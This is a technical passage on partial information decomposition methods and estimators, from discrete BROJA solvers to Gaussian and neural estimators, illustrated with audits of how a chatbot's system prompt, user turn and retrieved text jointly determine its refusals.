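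Lyu and colleagues, in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that changing how the atoms are added up cannot fix the problem. They compare two systems. The first has three independent exclusive-or triples, and each source holds one bit from each. The target takes its first bit from source 1, its second from source 2 and its third from source 3, each from a different triple. An observer can get each target bit from one source or from the other two combined, so the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are 1 bit each, and the total is 3 bits. The second system is equivalent to the chatbot with the policy note. On their account, it has the same three atoms but a total of only 2 bits.

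If two systems have identical atoms but different totals, no function of the atoms can give the right total for both. Lyu and colleagues call this subsystem inconsistency. Their theorem assumes independent identity and their version of Williams and Beer's original axioms.

Liardi and colleagues reply that Lyu and colleagues' proof of a contradiction for three or more sources relies on nonnegative atoms without listing that assumption. The two-system argument relies on the same unlisted assumption, so it rules out only decompositions without negative atoms. The Blackwell measure satisfies all the listed assumptions, and Möbius inversion guarantees that its atoms sum to the total. Under this measure the two systems have different atoms, because {12}{13}{23} is zero in the first and −1 bit in the second.

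Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, try to avoid axioms. They consider only targets made of separate components, where each group of sources reveals a given component either completely or not at all. An atom's value is then the entropy of the components with its label. They again start from the system with a 3-bit total, then constrain the third target bit to be the exclusive-or of the other two. The total drops to 2 bits, but the same groups can still recover each component, so the atoms stay at 1 bit each.

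The example does show that the lattice omits how components are related. Its labels record only which sources each component can be recovered from. The paper suggests recording the relations separately, for instance in a hypergraph. But its claim that the result holds regardless of any axioms is too strong. Entropy is never negative, so defining atoms as entropies already excludes the negative atom that would have made up the difference.

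The same paper offers a fix for the special case where the target is the three sources themselves. The three atoms in the counterexample are then equal, and the sum leaves one of them out, giving 3 − 1 = 2 bits. This makes the same correction as the −1 bit atom, but through the rule for summing atoms. Matthias and colleagues object that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information.

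### Merging parts of the prompt

An auditor can avoid the three-source lattice by treating two parts of the prompt as one source. Any two-source measure, including BROJA, then applies, but the choice of which parts to merge changes what the decomposition measures.

For the same chatbot and policy note, we can code only whether the model refuses, which it does whenever the note says "off topic". This output has 1 bit of entropy. The note alone determines the output, and so do the system prompt and user turn together. The full lattice would put the whole bit in {3}{12}. Two of the three parts can be merged in three ways. In each case, if no atom is negative, the equations fix all four atoms regardless of the measure.

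| Grouping | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt / user turn and note | 1 bit unique to the user turn and note | Does the system prompt tell an observer anything, alone or in addition to the rest? |
| User turn / system prompt and note | 1 bit unique to the system prompt and note | Does the user turn tell an observer anything, alone or in addition to the rest? |
| Note / system prompt and user turn | 1 bit redundant | Could an observer without the note have predicted the refusal? |

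An auditor who used only the first grouping would report that the system prompt contributed nothing, but the last grouping shows that the system prompt and user turn are enough to predict every refusal. Both findings are correct. The note already contains the result of comparing the system prompt with the question, so the system prompt adds nothing to the rest of the input.

Suppose instead that the retrieved text is irrelevant and the model decides whether to refuse by comparing the system prompt with the user turn. Separating the system prompt from the rest gives 1 bit of synergy, while separating the retrieved text from the rest gives 1 bit of unique information for the merged system prompt and user turn. In the second case, the synergy is still present inside the merged source, but a two-source decomposition can't show it.

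Merging the user turn and the retrieved text into one source reduces the lattice from eighteen atoms to four. The information unique to the system prompt is still the single atom {1}. Redundancy is the sum of four of the original atoms, and synergy is the sum of another four. The remaining nine all count as unique to the merged pair, so the auditor can't tell whether the user turn matters, the retrieved text matters, or only their combination does. Lyu and colleagues point out that merging also combines synergies of different orders. Here the synergy term includes {12} and {13}, which need only two parts, as well as {123}, which needs all three.

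### Calculating only some of the amounts

An auditor whose question concerns one atom may not need to compute the other seventeen. Computing the information unique to the system prompt requires only the first grouping in the table. Lyu and colleagues also propose formulas for the unique information of each source and for the synergy of all the sources, without using the lattice. However, these amounts don't add up to the total, so an auditor could say how much information is unique to the system prompt, but not how the rest divides among the other atoms.

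With I-min, the auditor can also skip some calculations. Redundancy under this measure never increases going down the lattice, so if it is zero for one label, every atom below is zero too, as Williams and Beer note. Rosas and colleagues developed a coarser option, the backbone lattice, which Liardi and colleagues describe in their review. It collapses the atoms into a one-dimensional series, which leaves far fewer terms but loses most of the detail about which sources were involved.

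Another approach is to decompose every pair of sources, ignoring the others each time. This is practical even with many retrieved documents, since a system prompt, a user turn and ten documents make 66 pairs. But it can count the same information twice. With the policy note, decomposing the system prompt and user turn gives 1 bit of synergy, and decomposing the system prompt and the note gives 1 bit unique to the note. Adding these would give 2 bits for an output with only 1 bit of entropy, because both results describe the same bit.

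Decomposing pairs of sources can also miss information completely. Williams and Beer give the example of three-way parity, in which the output depends on whether an odd number of three independent bits equal 1. Knowing one or two of the bits reveals nothing about the output, so every atom in each pair's decomposition is zero, even though all three bits together determine the output. Decomposing triplets would reveal this synergy but miss a four-way one. The twelve sources above also make 220 triplets, with eighteen atoms each.

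### O-information and other Shannon invariants

Some combinations of atoms have the same value under every redundancy measure because they can be calculated from entropies alone. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues call these combinations Shannon invariants in their 2025 paper *Shannon invariants*. Co-information for two sources is one example, since it always equals redundancy minus synergy.

Co-information and interaction information don't extend well to three sources. Williams and Beer found that interaction information is +1 bit both for three-way parity, which is pure synergy, and for three sources that are all copies of the output, which is pure redundancy.

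O-information avoids this particular failure. For n variables Z₁ to Zₙ it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z₁,…,Zₙ) + Σ [H(Zᵢ) − H(all variables except Zᵢ)].

A positive O-information means that redundancy dominates, and a negative one means that synergy does. When the four variables are three prompt parts and the output, the copies give +2 bits and three-way parity gives −2 bits. O-information treats the output like any other variable, which is a drawback for an auditor. If the three prompt parts are copies of each other and the output is an unrelated coin flip, O-information is still +1 bit. A test set whose prompt parts match could therefore produce a positive value whatever the model did.

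The redundancy-synergy index keeps the output separate. It is the sum of the single-source informations minus the joint information:

RSI = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) − I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

Gutknecht and colleagues show that dividing instead of subtracting gives a quantity with a clearer meaning. The average degree of redundancy is

r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

This is the number of individual sources that can supply a piece of the information, averaged over all the information. They also define an average degree of vulnerability,

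v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | all other sources) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y),

which is the average number of sources whose loss would make a piece of the information unavailable. Both are undefined if the sources provide no information about the output.

| System with three prompt parts | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Every part is a copy of the output | 3 | 0 |
| Three-way parity | 0 | 3 |
| Only the system prompt matters, and the parts are independent | 1 | 1 |
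| Refusal with the policy note | 1 | 0 |
| Reply that states all three facts | 1.5 | 0 |

The last row is the counterexample, where I-min and the Blackwell measure differ on almost everything, but their atoms give the same two averages. These averages also require far fewer quantities. For five sources, eleven mutual informations replace 7,579 atoms.

The values r̄ and v̄ do not identify the sources. A model that obeys only its system prompt has the same r̄ and v̄ as one that obeys only the retrieved text, although a developer would consider the second a serious fault. The auditor can inspect the separate terms in each sum to find which source is responsible, but those terms still mix atoms. For example, I(X₁;Y|X₂,X₃) combines the information unique to the system prompt with every synergy that requires the system prompt.

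## Estimators for discrete and Gaussian data

The calculations so far started from known probabilities, but an auditor has only a set of runs. Some estimators count how often each combination of inputs and output occurs in those runs. Others use the covariances between numerical variables or the distances between individual runs.

### Solving for BROJA from a table

Makkeh, Theis and Vicente (2018), in *BROJA-2PID*, describe a Python program that takes a table of probabilities p(x₁,x₂,y) and returns the four BROJA atoms. BROJA searches over every distribution q with the same two source-target tables as the data. The program solves this problem:

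minimise Σ q(x₁,x₂,y) log₂ [q(x₁,x₂,y) / q(x₁,x₂)]

subject to

Σ q(x₁,x₂,y) = p(x₁,y), summing over x₂, for every x₁ and y

Σ q(x₁,x₂,y) = p(x₂,y), summing over x₁, for every x₂ and y

q(x₁,x₂,y) ≥ 0.

The objective is −H(Y|X₁,X₂) under q. The constraints fix H(Y), so the q that minimises this objective also minimises the joint information. This minimum is called the union information and equals R + U₁ + U₂. The synergy is the real joint information minus the union information, and U₁ is the union information minus I(X₂;Y). The problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

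The table for the medical chatbot with the AND rule is small enough to solve by hand. The constraints leave one free number, a, which can be anything from 0 to 1/4.

| System prompt | Question | Output | Real probability | Allowed q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lenient | other | answers | 1/4 | 1/4 + a |
| lenient | medical | answers | 1/4 | 1/4 − a |
| restrictive | other | answers | 1/4 | 1/4 − a |
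| restrictive | medical | answers | 0 | a |
| restrictive | medical | refuses | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the real system a is 0, and the two inputs determine the output. Raising a makes the output uncertain when the system prompt is restrictive and the question is medical. At a = 1/8 the joint information falls from 0.811 to 0.467 bits, and at a = 1/4 it reaches its minimum of 0.311 bits. Synergy is therefore 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. Each input alone also provides 0.311 bits, so neither provides unique information and redundancy is 0.311 bits.

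At this solution two of the allowed probabilities are zero. The objective isn't smooth where a probability reaches zero, which causes numerical trouble for standard solvers. BROJA-2PID avoids this by giving each cell an extra variable r and maximising the sum of the r's, subject to

r(x₁,x₂,y) ≤ q(x₁,x₂,y) ln [q(x₁,x₂) / q(x₁,x₂,y)].

Constraints of this form define an exponential cone, for which specialised solvers exist. The solver also works on the dual problem, whose value can never exceed the minimum. If the value of the solution equals the dual value, the solution is optimal. The program reports the gap between the two values along with the atoms.

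Each cell has one unknown probability, so ten system prompts, fifty kinds of question and two outputs give 1,000 unknowns. Makkeh and colleagues tried random tables with up to 18 values per variable, or 5,832 cells, and each took less than 50 minutes on one processor core. The solver reached the optimum in at least 99% of cases at every size. In the other cases the gap was very large, but the program can still return atoms, so an auditor has to check the gap before using them. A small gap shows that the program solved the problem for the table it received, but not that the table came from enough runs.

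### Three sources

*MaxEnt3D_Pid* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to three sources, using a decomposition that Chicharro proposed. The program of the same name takes a table of three sources and a target. It solves four minimisation problems, one for the information that all three sources jointly provide and one for each pair of sources, keeping all three source-target tables fixed in each problem.

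The program returns eight amounts rather than eighteen atoms: the synergy, the information unique to each source, the information each pair shares but the third source lacks, and the information all three share. Splitting the synergistic and unique amounts into finer parts requires additional runs of the two-source solver.

In one example, the target is the AND of two bits, and a third source copies the first bit. For the medical chatbot, the copy could be a retrieved note that repeats the system prompt's policy. In the solver's log, the remaining uncertainty at the optimum is 0.347 nats, or 0.5 bits. The synergy is therefore 0.5 bits, the same as without the copy.

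If the solver returns a poor solution to any of the four problems, the program adjusts the values to satisfy the equations that link the atoms. The results can therefore add up correctly even after the solver fails, so the reported errors again need checking. Some atoms can also be negative when one variable determines another, as in the chatbot example with the policy note.

### Turning continuous data into a table

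A table needs categories, but many variables are continuous, such as a classifier's score for how harmful a request looks. Binning divides the range of a score into intervals and records only which interval each run falls in. Auditors often choose intervals that each contain the same number of runs. Clustering groups nearby vectors, such as document embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the documents' meaning), and records only which group each vector belongs to.

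The number of bins can change which atom the information belongs to, even with unlimited data. Suppose user turns have harmfulness scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model asks a clarifying question when the score is between 0.25 and 0.75. The test set uses system prompt A in the first and third quarters of the score range and system prompt B in the second and fourth.

| Bins for the user turn | I(user turn; output) | I(system prompt; output) | Joint information | Result |
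|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit unique to the user turn |
| Two | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit of synergy |

With two bins, the chance of a clarifying question is one half whether the score is low or high. The system prompt then reveals which half of its bin the score was in, a detail that the binning removed. An auditor would report that the model combined two inputs when it used only one.

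More bins would fix this example but require more runs. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, simulated pairs of neurons responding to a stimulus. With too few samples, the estimates of synergy and redundancy were both too high, synergy by much more. For S target values, R bins per source and N samples, the excess synergy grows roughly as SR²/N, because estimating the joint information requires filling every cell of the table. The excess redundancy grows no faster than SR/N. Doubling the number of bins per source therefore roughly quadruples the excess synergy and at most doubles the excess redundancy. In some simulations, the uncorrected estimates showed more synergy than redundancy when redundancy was actually larger.

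As a rule of thumb, Lorenz and colleagues suggest using more than 4SR² samples, together with a bias correction. For a refusal coded as yes or no (S = 2) and two sources with ten clusters each (R = 10), that means more than 800 runs, or more than 3,200 with twenty clusters each. With 512 samples and the same number of bins for all three variables, their best correction kept the estimates accurate up to six bins, compared with two without correction.

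### Gaussian variables

If the variables are jointly Gaussian, a covariance matrix replaces the table. The entropy of a Gaussian target Y with d dimensions and covariance matrix Σ_Y is

h(Y) = ½ log₂ [(2πe)^d det Σ_Y].

The determinant measures how widely the values spread. When an observer learns a source X, the target is still Gaussian but has a smaller covariance matrix, which is the same whatever the value of X:

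Σ_{Y|X} = Σ_Y − Σ_{YX} Σ_X⁻¹ Σ_{XY}.

Subtracting the remaining entropy from the original cancels the constants:

I(X;Y) = ½ log₂ (det Σ_Y / det Σ_{Y|X}).

For example, let Y be a single number with variance 1, and let X be Y plus independent noise of variance 1. Knowing X halves the variance of Y, so X provides ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits.

Barrett showed in 2015 that BROJA reduces to the minimum rule when the target is a single Gaussian variable. In that case, adding noise to the more informative source can imitate the other, so the less informative source has no unique information.

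If two sources each equal Y plus their own independent noise of variance 1, together they reduce the variance of Y to one third. They jointly provide 0.79 bits, which BROJA splits into 0.5 bits of redundancy and 0.29 bits of synergy. The synergy is the benefit of averaging two noisy readings. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, object that BROJA confuses having unique information with having more information. Their "do" measure gives 0.21 bits of redundancy, 0.29 bits unique to each source and no synergy. Both sets of figures are exact under their own definitions, so a better estimator wouldn't settle the disagreement.

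When the target has several dimensions, one source may be more informative about some directions and less informative about others, and the minimum rule no longer matches BROJA. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues handled this case in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) by searching only over Gaussian distributions. Only the covariance between the two sources can then vary, so the number of unknowns is the product of the sources' dimensions. The search repeatedly adjusts these unknowns to lower the joint information while keeping the covariance matrix valid. Zhao and colleagues proved in 2025 that no non-Gaussian distribution can give lower joint information, which was previously an open question.

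Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, removed the search. Let Γ₁ and Γ₂ be the target's covariance matrices given the first and second source. The method finds directions v and numbers λ that satisfy

Γ₂v = λΓ₁v.

A λ above 1 means that the second source leaves more variance than the first in that direction. The unique information is then

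U₁ = ½ Σ max(log₂ λ, 0) and U₂ = ½ Σ max(−log₂ λ, 0),

summing over all the λ's. In effect, the formula applies the minimum rule separately in each direction.

One of their test systems has a target made of two independent numbers with variance 1. Each source contains a separate noisy copy of each number, scaled by 3 and 1 in the first source and by 1 and √2 in the second. Each copy has its own noise of variance 1. The numbers' remaining variances are 1/10 and 1/2 given the first source, and 1/2 and 1/3 given the second. The λ's are therefore 5 and 2/3, which gives the BROJA row below.

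| Measure | Redundancy | Unique to source 1 | Unique to source 2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Minimum rule | 1.29 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.57 |

The minimum rule misses the second source's advantage on the second number and roughly doubles the synergy.

The computation for the closed form grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, but it doesn't iterate. In high dimensions it was more than 100 times faster than the search methods. It needs an invertible covariance matrix, so the number of runs must exceed the combined dimensions of the target and the larger source. With fewer runs, an auditor has to reduce the dimensions or regularise the matrix, for instance by adding a small constant to its diagonal.

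### Correcting the bias of Gaussian estimates

Covariances estimated from a finite sample also make the information look larger than it is. For Gaussian mutual information, the average excess depends only on the number of samples and dimensions, and a known formula removes it. The union information has no such formula, so Venkatesh and colleagues, who proposed the first correction for PID, assumed that the union and joint information are inflated by the same proportion.

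Lorenz and colleagues found that the union information is inflated much less than the proportional correction assumes. Suppose the estimated joint information is 10 bits, of which 4 are excess, and the estimated union information is 6 bits, of which 1 is excess. The correction takes 40% off both, which leaves 3.6 bits of union information instead of the correct 5. Synergy and redundancy are then each 1.4 bits too high. In Lorenz and colleagues' simulations, the error left by this correction could be as large as 30–40% of the true joint information.

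They propose averaging two other estimates of the excess. For the first, they generate new samples from the fitted Gaussian distribution and measure how far the estimates rise above the fitted values. For the second, they shuffle the targets among the samples, so any remaining information must be spurious. The error was negligible when the number of samples was more than 12 times the dimension of each variable. By this rule, two prompt embeddings and a response embedding of 1,000 dimensions each would need more than 12,000 runs.

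Sheelo and colleagues applied the averaged correction to brain scans of eight people, who each viewed up to 9,841 images. The scans had up to 3,704 dimensions in total per person. For one target region, the correction reduced the average joint information from 242 to 115 bits and the synergy from 73 to 24 bits. After they shuffled the target, the uncorrected estimate of joint information was still 127 bits. The correction brought every atom in the shuffled data to within about 1 bit of zero on average, even though there were fewer samples than the rule of thumb requires. All 656 decompositions took 14.5 minutes, compared with a projected 21 days for the fastest earlier method.

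### Many Gaussian sources

The paper by Lyu and colleagues also gives closed formulas for any number of Gaussian sources. They build on the artificial sources of the "do" measure. To find the total synergy, the method calculates the target's covariance given artificial copies of the individual sources, Ψ_ind, and given the real sources together, Ψ_all. The total synergy is

½ log₂ (det Ψ_ind / det Ψ_all).

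Other formulas give each source's unique information and split the synergy by how many sources it requires.

Its main test has five sources. Two of them contain the same part of the target, hidden by noise that cancels when the two are added. The other three contain a second part, hidden in the same way. The method correctly picks out the pair and the triple, but the breakdown by order is hard to interpret. It gives 5.4 bits for pairs, 4.7 for triples, 0.5 for groups of four and −1.3 for all five, although the design contains no cancellation that needs four or five sources. The paper treats these values as signed effects, so an auditor should not read them as amounts of information.

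The total synergy and the unique information each took less than a second to compute with 300 sources. The full breakdown by order exceeded a 1,000-second limit at 15 sources. Table-based methods reached the limit at between 4 and 15 sources, even with only three bins per variable.

In *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025) instead extend BROJA's union information to many sources and many targets. They hold the covariance of every source-target pair fixed and minimise the joint information over Gaussian distributions, which is again a convex problem. In general the result is only an upper bound on the union information, because a non-Gaussian distribution might give a lower value. Their estimate of the remaining information, which they interpret as higher-order, may therefore be too low.

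### Nearest neighbours

For continuous variables that aren't Gaussian, Ehrlich and colleagues published an estimator of the shared-exclusions measure in 2024. The measure conditions on X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂, which has zero probability for continuous variables, so the estimator uses nearby runs.

For each run, the method sets a distance and counts three groups among the N runs. The first group has a similar value of X₁ or a similar value of X₂, the second has a similar output, and the third meets both conditions. If the groups contain n, m and k runs, the redundancy for that run is roughly

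log₂ [kN / (nm)].

With 1,000 runs and counts of n = 50, m = 40 and k = 5, this gives log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits. The distance varies from run to run to keep k fixed, which gives finer resolution where the data are dense. In practice, a smoother function replaces the logarithms to reduce the error from small counts. Averaging over runs gives the redundancy, and similar counts give the mutual information terms needed for the other atoms.

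The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the result depends on the units of the sources. Multiplying X₁ by a large number leaves few runs with a similar X₁, so the "or" condition depends almost entirely on X₂. The redundancy then approaches I(X₂;Y), even though rescaling doesn't change the information X₁ carries about Y. An auditor therefore has to put the sources on a common scale first. Nearest-neighbour methods also need many runs in high dimensions, where even the closest runs are far apart.

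### Tests against known answers

| Estimator | Test system | Input | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA-2PID | Logic gates, including AND and exclusive-or | True probabilities | About 10⁻⁹ |
| BROJA-2PID | Target that copies two independent sources, up to 100 values each | True probabilities | At most 10⁻⁸ % |
| Closed-form Gaussian BROJA | Two-dimensional target and sources | True covariances | Within 3 × 10⁻¹¹ bits of the search methods |
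| Closed-form "do" measure | Five sources, two-dimensional target | 1,000 samples, 50 trials | Average within 0.003 bits, standard deviation below 0.05 bits |
| Gaussian BROJA with averaged correction | Simulated Gaussian data of varying dimension | 256 samples | About 0.1 bits or less, against several bits uncorrected |

The tiny errors in the first three rows are numerical, because those tests supplied the true distribution. An auditor's errors will, at best, be closer to those in the last two rows. Venkatesh and colleagues also checked their search method in higher dimensions by combining independent copies of a small system, which should double every atom each time the size doubles. The results followed this pattern up to 128 dimensions per variable, again with the true covariances.

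Data that aren't Gaussian are a harder test for Gaussian estimators. Venkatesh and colleagues simulated neural spike counts from Poisson distributions and calculated the true BROJA atoms from the probabilities. Their Gaussian method came close to those values using only covariances from a million samples. Lorenz and colleagues had less success with real recordings. Using the Gaussian method, they found extremely little information in two of three sets of spike data, and they recommend tables for discrete responses.

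The Gaussian method fails completely for the cooking and coding chatbot. If we code each input and the output as 0 or 1, every covariance between them is zero, because the output depends only on whether the inputs match. The Gaussian formulas therefore give zero for all four atoms, whereas a table gives the correct 1 bit of synergy.

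## Neural estimators for embeddings

A table gave the right answer for the cooking and coding chatbot because each input had two values and every combination recurred. Real prompts rarely repeat. Software usually represents a text as an embedding with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and two different texts almost never have the same embedding.

Suppose a model refuses at random half the time, and an auditor has 1,000 runs of it, each with a different system prompt and a different user turn. In a table with a separate entry for each embedding, every system prompt and every user turn appears once, next to a single output, so each input seems to determine the output on its own. The table therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, although neither input provides any information about the output.

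Coarser categories help only a little, because splitting each of 1,000 dimensions into high and low still gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. Hourican, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* that even nine variables with three levels each have 19,683 combinations, so a survey of 24,292 people has only about one person per combination. Clustering the embeddings can put enough data in each cell, but it discards detail, which can move information from one atom to another. Neural estimators instead use networks that generalise from one embedding to similar ones, so no prompt has to occur twice.

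### BATCH

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, introduced BATCH, which estimates the BROJA atoms. As with a table, the aim is to find the lowest joint information among all distributions with the same source-target relations as the data. For a coded refusal, the procedure would be:

1. Train three classifiers to predict the output: one from the system prompt's embedding, one from the user turn's, and one from both. Freeze them.
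2. Draw a batch of runs (256 in the paper) and pair every system prompt in it with every user turn, including pairs that never occurred together.
3. Give each pair i, j and each output y a score, A(i,j,y) = exp[f₁(x₁ᵢ,y) · f₂(x₂ⱼ,y)], where f₁ and f₂ are small networks that output vectors.
4. Use Sinkhorn scaling to turn the scores into probabilities that match the predictions of the two single-source classifiers.
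5. Calculate the joint information of the result, adjust f₁ and f₂ to lower it, and repeat with a new batch.

Sinkhorn scaling adjusts the rows and columns in turn. In this example, the classifiers predict a refusal rate of 0.8 for one system prompt, 0.2 for the other, and 0.5 for each user turn.

| Scores for "refuses" | User turn A | User turn B | Required total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict system prompt | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
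| Lenient system prompt | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Required total | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Scaling the rows gives 0.6 and 0.2 for the strict prompt and 0.1 and 0.1 for the lenient one. The columns now add up to 0.7 and 0.3. Scaling them to 0.5 each changes the row totals to 0.76 and 0.24, so the rows need scaling again. Repeated scaling brings the numbers to 0.44 and 0.36 in the first row and 0.06 and 0.14 in the second, which meets all four requirements. The scores for "answers" go through the same process.

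The lowest joint information that the search finds is the union information, R + U₁ + U₂. The atoms follow by subtraction as in the last section, with the classifiers supplying the three mutual informations. (The paper's appendix sets R equal to the union information, which is correct only if neither source has any unique information.)

BATCH needs a separate array of scores for each possible output, so the target must have a finite number of possible values. It can be a refusal coded as yes or no, but not an embedding of the response. Running time also increases with the number of categories. Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, timed BATCH at 28 minutes on a dataset with two classes and almost 17 hours on one with 101.

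Each source also has to be a vector of fixed length. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) both use BATCH to study models that take images and text. The second averages the vectors of all the tokens in an input. Averaging over a long system prompt could easily obscure a one-line rule about medical advice.

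### Continuous unique information

Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, look for the same BROJA minimum without Sinkhorn scaling. They first replace each value with its rank among the runs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A copula is a function that describes how the ranks of several variables go together. For two sources and a target, it splits into three factors:

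c(y,x₁,x₂) = c(y,x₁) · c(y,x₂) · c(x₁,x₂ given y).

The first two factors describe how each source relates to the target. BROJA holds these relations fixed, so Pakman and colleagues fit both factors to the data and then keep them unchanged. The search varies only the third factor, which describes how the sources relate to each other at a given target value. Every candidate therefore meets the BROJA constraints.

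The method gives the third factor a Gaussian form with a single correlation, which a neural network sets for each target value. Calculating I(X₁;Y|X₂) for a candidate requires an integral with no closed form. A second network approximates this integral in a way that can only overestimate the result, giving an upper bound that is lowered by training both networks together. The method is variational because it replaces a quantity that is hard to minimise with a bound that is easier to minimise.

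The estimate of unique information tends to be too high because the optimization may not fully minimize the bound, and the best distribution may not have a Gaussian third factor. Errors in fitting the first two factors can make the estimate too high or too low.

The exact answer is known for three Gaussian variables. For example, if the first source has a correlation of 0.8 with the target and the second 0.6, the first has ½ log₂(0.64/0.36) = 0.415 bits of unique information. The estimates agreed closely with such exact values over a range of correlations. Because ranks don't change when a variable is rescaled, the method also avoids the dependence on units that affects the nearest-neighbour estimator.

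However, Pakman and colleagues implemented it only for variables that are single numbers. An auditor could apply their implementation to a harmfulness score for the user turn, a strictness score for the system prompt and the model's probability of refusing, but not to embeddings.

### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a chain of invertible functions that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, usually a Gaussian. Since the original values can be recovered, the transformed variable carries the same information. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) uses this to extend Gaussian BROJA to non-Gaussian data. Its method, Flow-PID, trains one flow for each source and one for the target, making each source-target pair as close to Gaussian as possible. It then decomposes the transformed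 variables with a Gaussian method.

Flow-PID suits outputs that BATCH can't handle, such as response embeddings. Embeddings are continuous, so a flow can map them to Gaussian variables, but no invertible function can do this for a yes/no refusal.

In the largest test with a known answer, the sources had 100 and 60 dimensions and the target had two.

| Method | Redundancy | Unique to source 1 | Unique to source 2 | Synergy |
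|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian method without flows | 1.48 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.13 |
| Flow-PID | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True value | 5.71 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.57 |

Without flows, the Gaussian method assigns unique information to the wrong source. Flow-PID assigns it to the right source but recovers only about a third of it and less than half of the synergy. The test was also favourable to Flow-PID, because Zhao and colleagues made the data by applying invertible functions to Gaussian variables, a distortion that flows can undo.

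Another concern is that the flows are trained on one source at a time. In the cooking and coding chatbot, neither input alone is related to refusal, so the flows have nothing to correct when each input is paired with refusal. If the joint information is then computed from the covariances of the transformed variables, the estimate could still miss the synergy.

### Two decoders that have to agree

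Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant Information Neural Estimation*, estimate redundancy directly with a method known as RINE. Two networks, called decoders, predict the output. One receives only the system prompt and the other only the user turn, and training penalises them for making different predictions. It minimises

½ [H_f₁(Y|X₁) + H_f₂(Y|X₂)] + β D(f₁,f₂).

H_f is the cross-entropy of decoder f, the average of log₂ [1/f(y|x)]. It is low when f gives high probability to the observed y. D is the average difference between the two decoders' predicted probabilities, and β is the weight of the penalty. The redundancy estimate is H(Y) minus the average cross-entropy of the two decoders.

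In the shared-language chatbot, either prompt part reveals the language of the reply, so both decoders can predict it with certainty, but neither can predict refusal. One of the output's two bits remains uncertain, so the redundancy is 1 bit. In the split chatbot, one decoder could predict the language and the other could predict refusal, but their predictions would then disagree. Both therefore have to predict the overall frequencies, and the redundancy is 0. Kleinman and colleagues estimated 0.977 and 0.006 bits for equivalent systems, using 10,000 samples.

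For the medical chatbot with the AND rule, RINE estimated 0.007 bits of redundancy, compared with 0.311 under BROJA. All four combinations of system prompt and question occur, so RINE's definition requires the prediction for a restrictive system prompt to match the predictions for medical and for other questions, and both of those to match the prediction for a lenient system prompt. Only a constant prediction satisfies this, so redundancy under RINE's definition is zero.

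The redundancy estimate also depends on the weight β. In another test, the first source always equals the output and the second differs from it in 0.1% of runs. Exact agreement would again force a constant prediction and a redundancy of zero. RINE gave 0.984 bits with β = 15, because disagreement in one run out of a thousand adds very little to the penalty. Most auditors would probably prefer that answer, but they then have to report β along with the result. Training also has to start with a low β and raise it slowly, because with a high penalty from the start, the decoders can settle on the same constant prediction and never learn anything.

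### Usable information

The choice of decoder also affects what counts as information. Kleinman and colleagues build on a quantity called usable information. For a family V of decoders, it is

I_V(X;Y) = H(Y) − min H_f(Y|X), over all decoders f in V.

If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be less. For example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its content as the plain text does, but a small network can't decrypt it, so the usable information may be zero. RINE restricts the decoders in the same way to measure redundancy. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), which uses RINE, explains that the formal definition the method approximates also depends on whether the decoders are deterministic or can add randomness.

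Suppose a model refuses when exactly one of two features is present in the user turn. A linear decoder on those two features would find no information about refusal, but a slightly larger network would find all of it. Neither result measures how much the language model itself can extract from the text. BATCH has the same limitation in practice, because it estimates mutual information with trained classifiers. Two audits are comparable only if they use similar decoders and the same embeddings.

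### Which way the errors go

Suppose an estimator puts redundancy ε bits too low, and the auditor already has correct values for the three mutual informations. The other atoms come from subtraction:

estimated U₁ = I(X₁;Y) − (R − ε) = U₁ + ε

estimated U₂ = I(X₂;Y) − (R − ε) = U₂ + ε

estimated S = S − ε.

For example, suppose the true redundancy is 0.5 bits, with 0.2 bits unique to the system prompt, 0.1 unique to the user turn and 0.1 of synergy. If the estimator gives only 0.4 bits of redundancy, the unique amounts rise to 0.3 and 0.2 and the synergy falls to zero. The total is still 0.9 bits, so checking it would not expose the error. An auditor would overstate how much each part of the prompt contributes alone and miss that the model also combines them.

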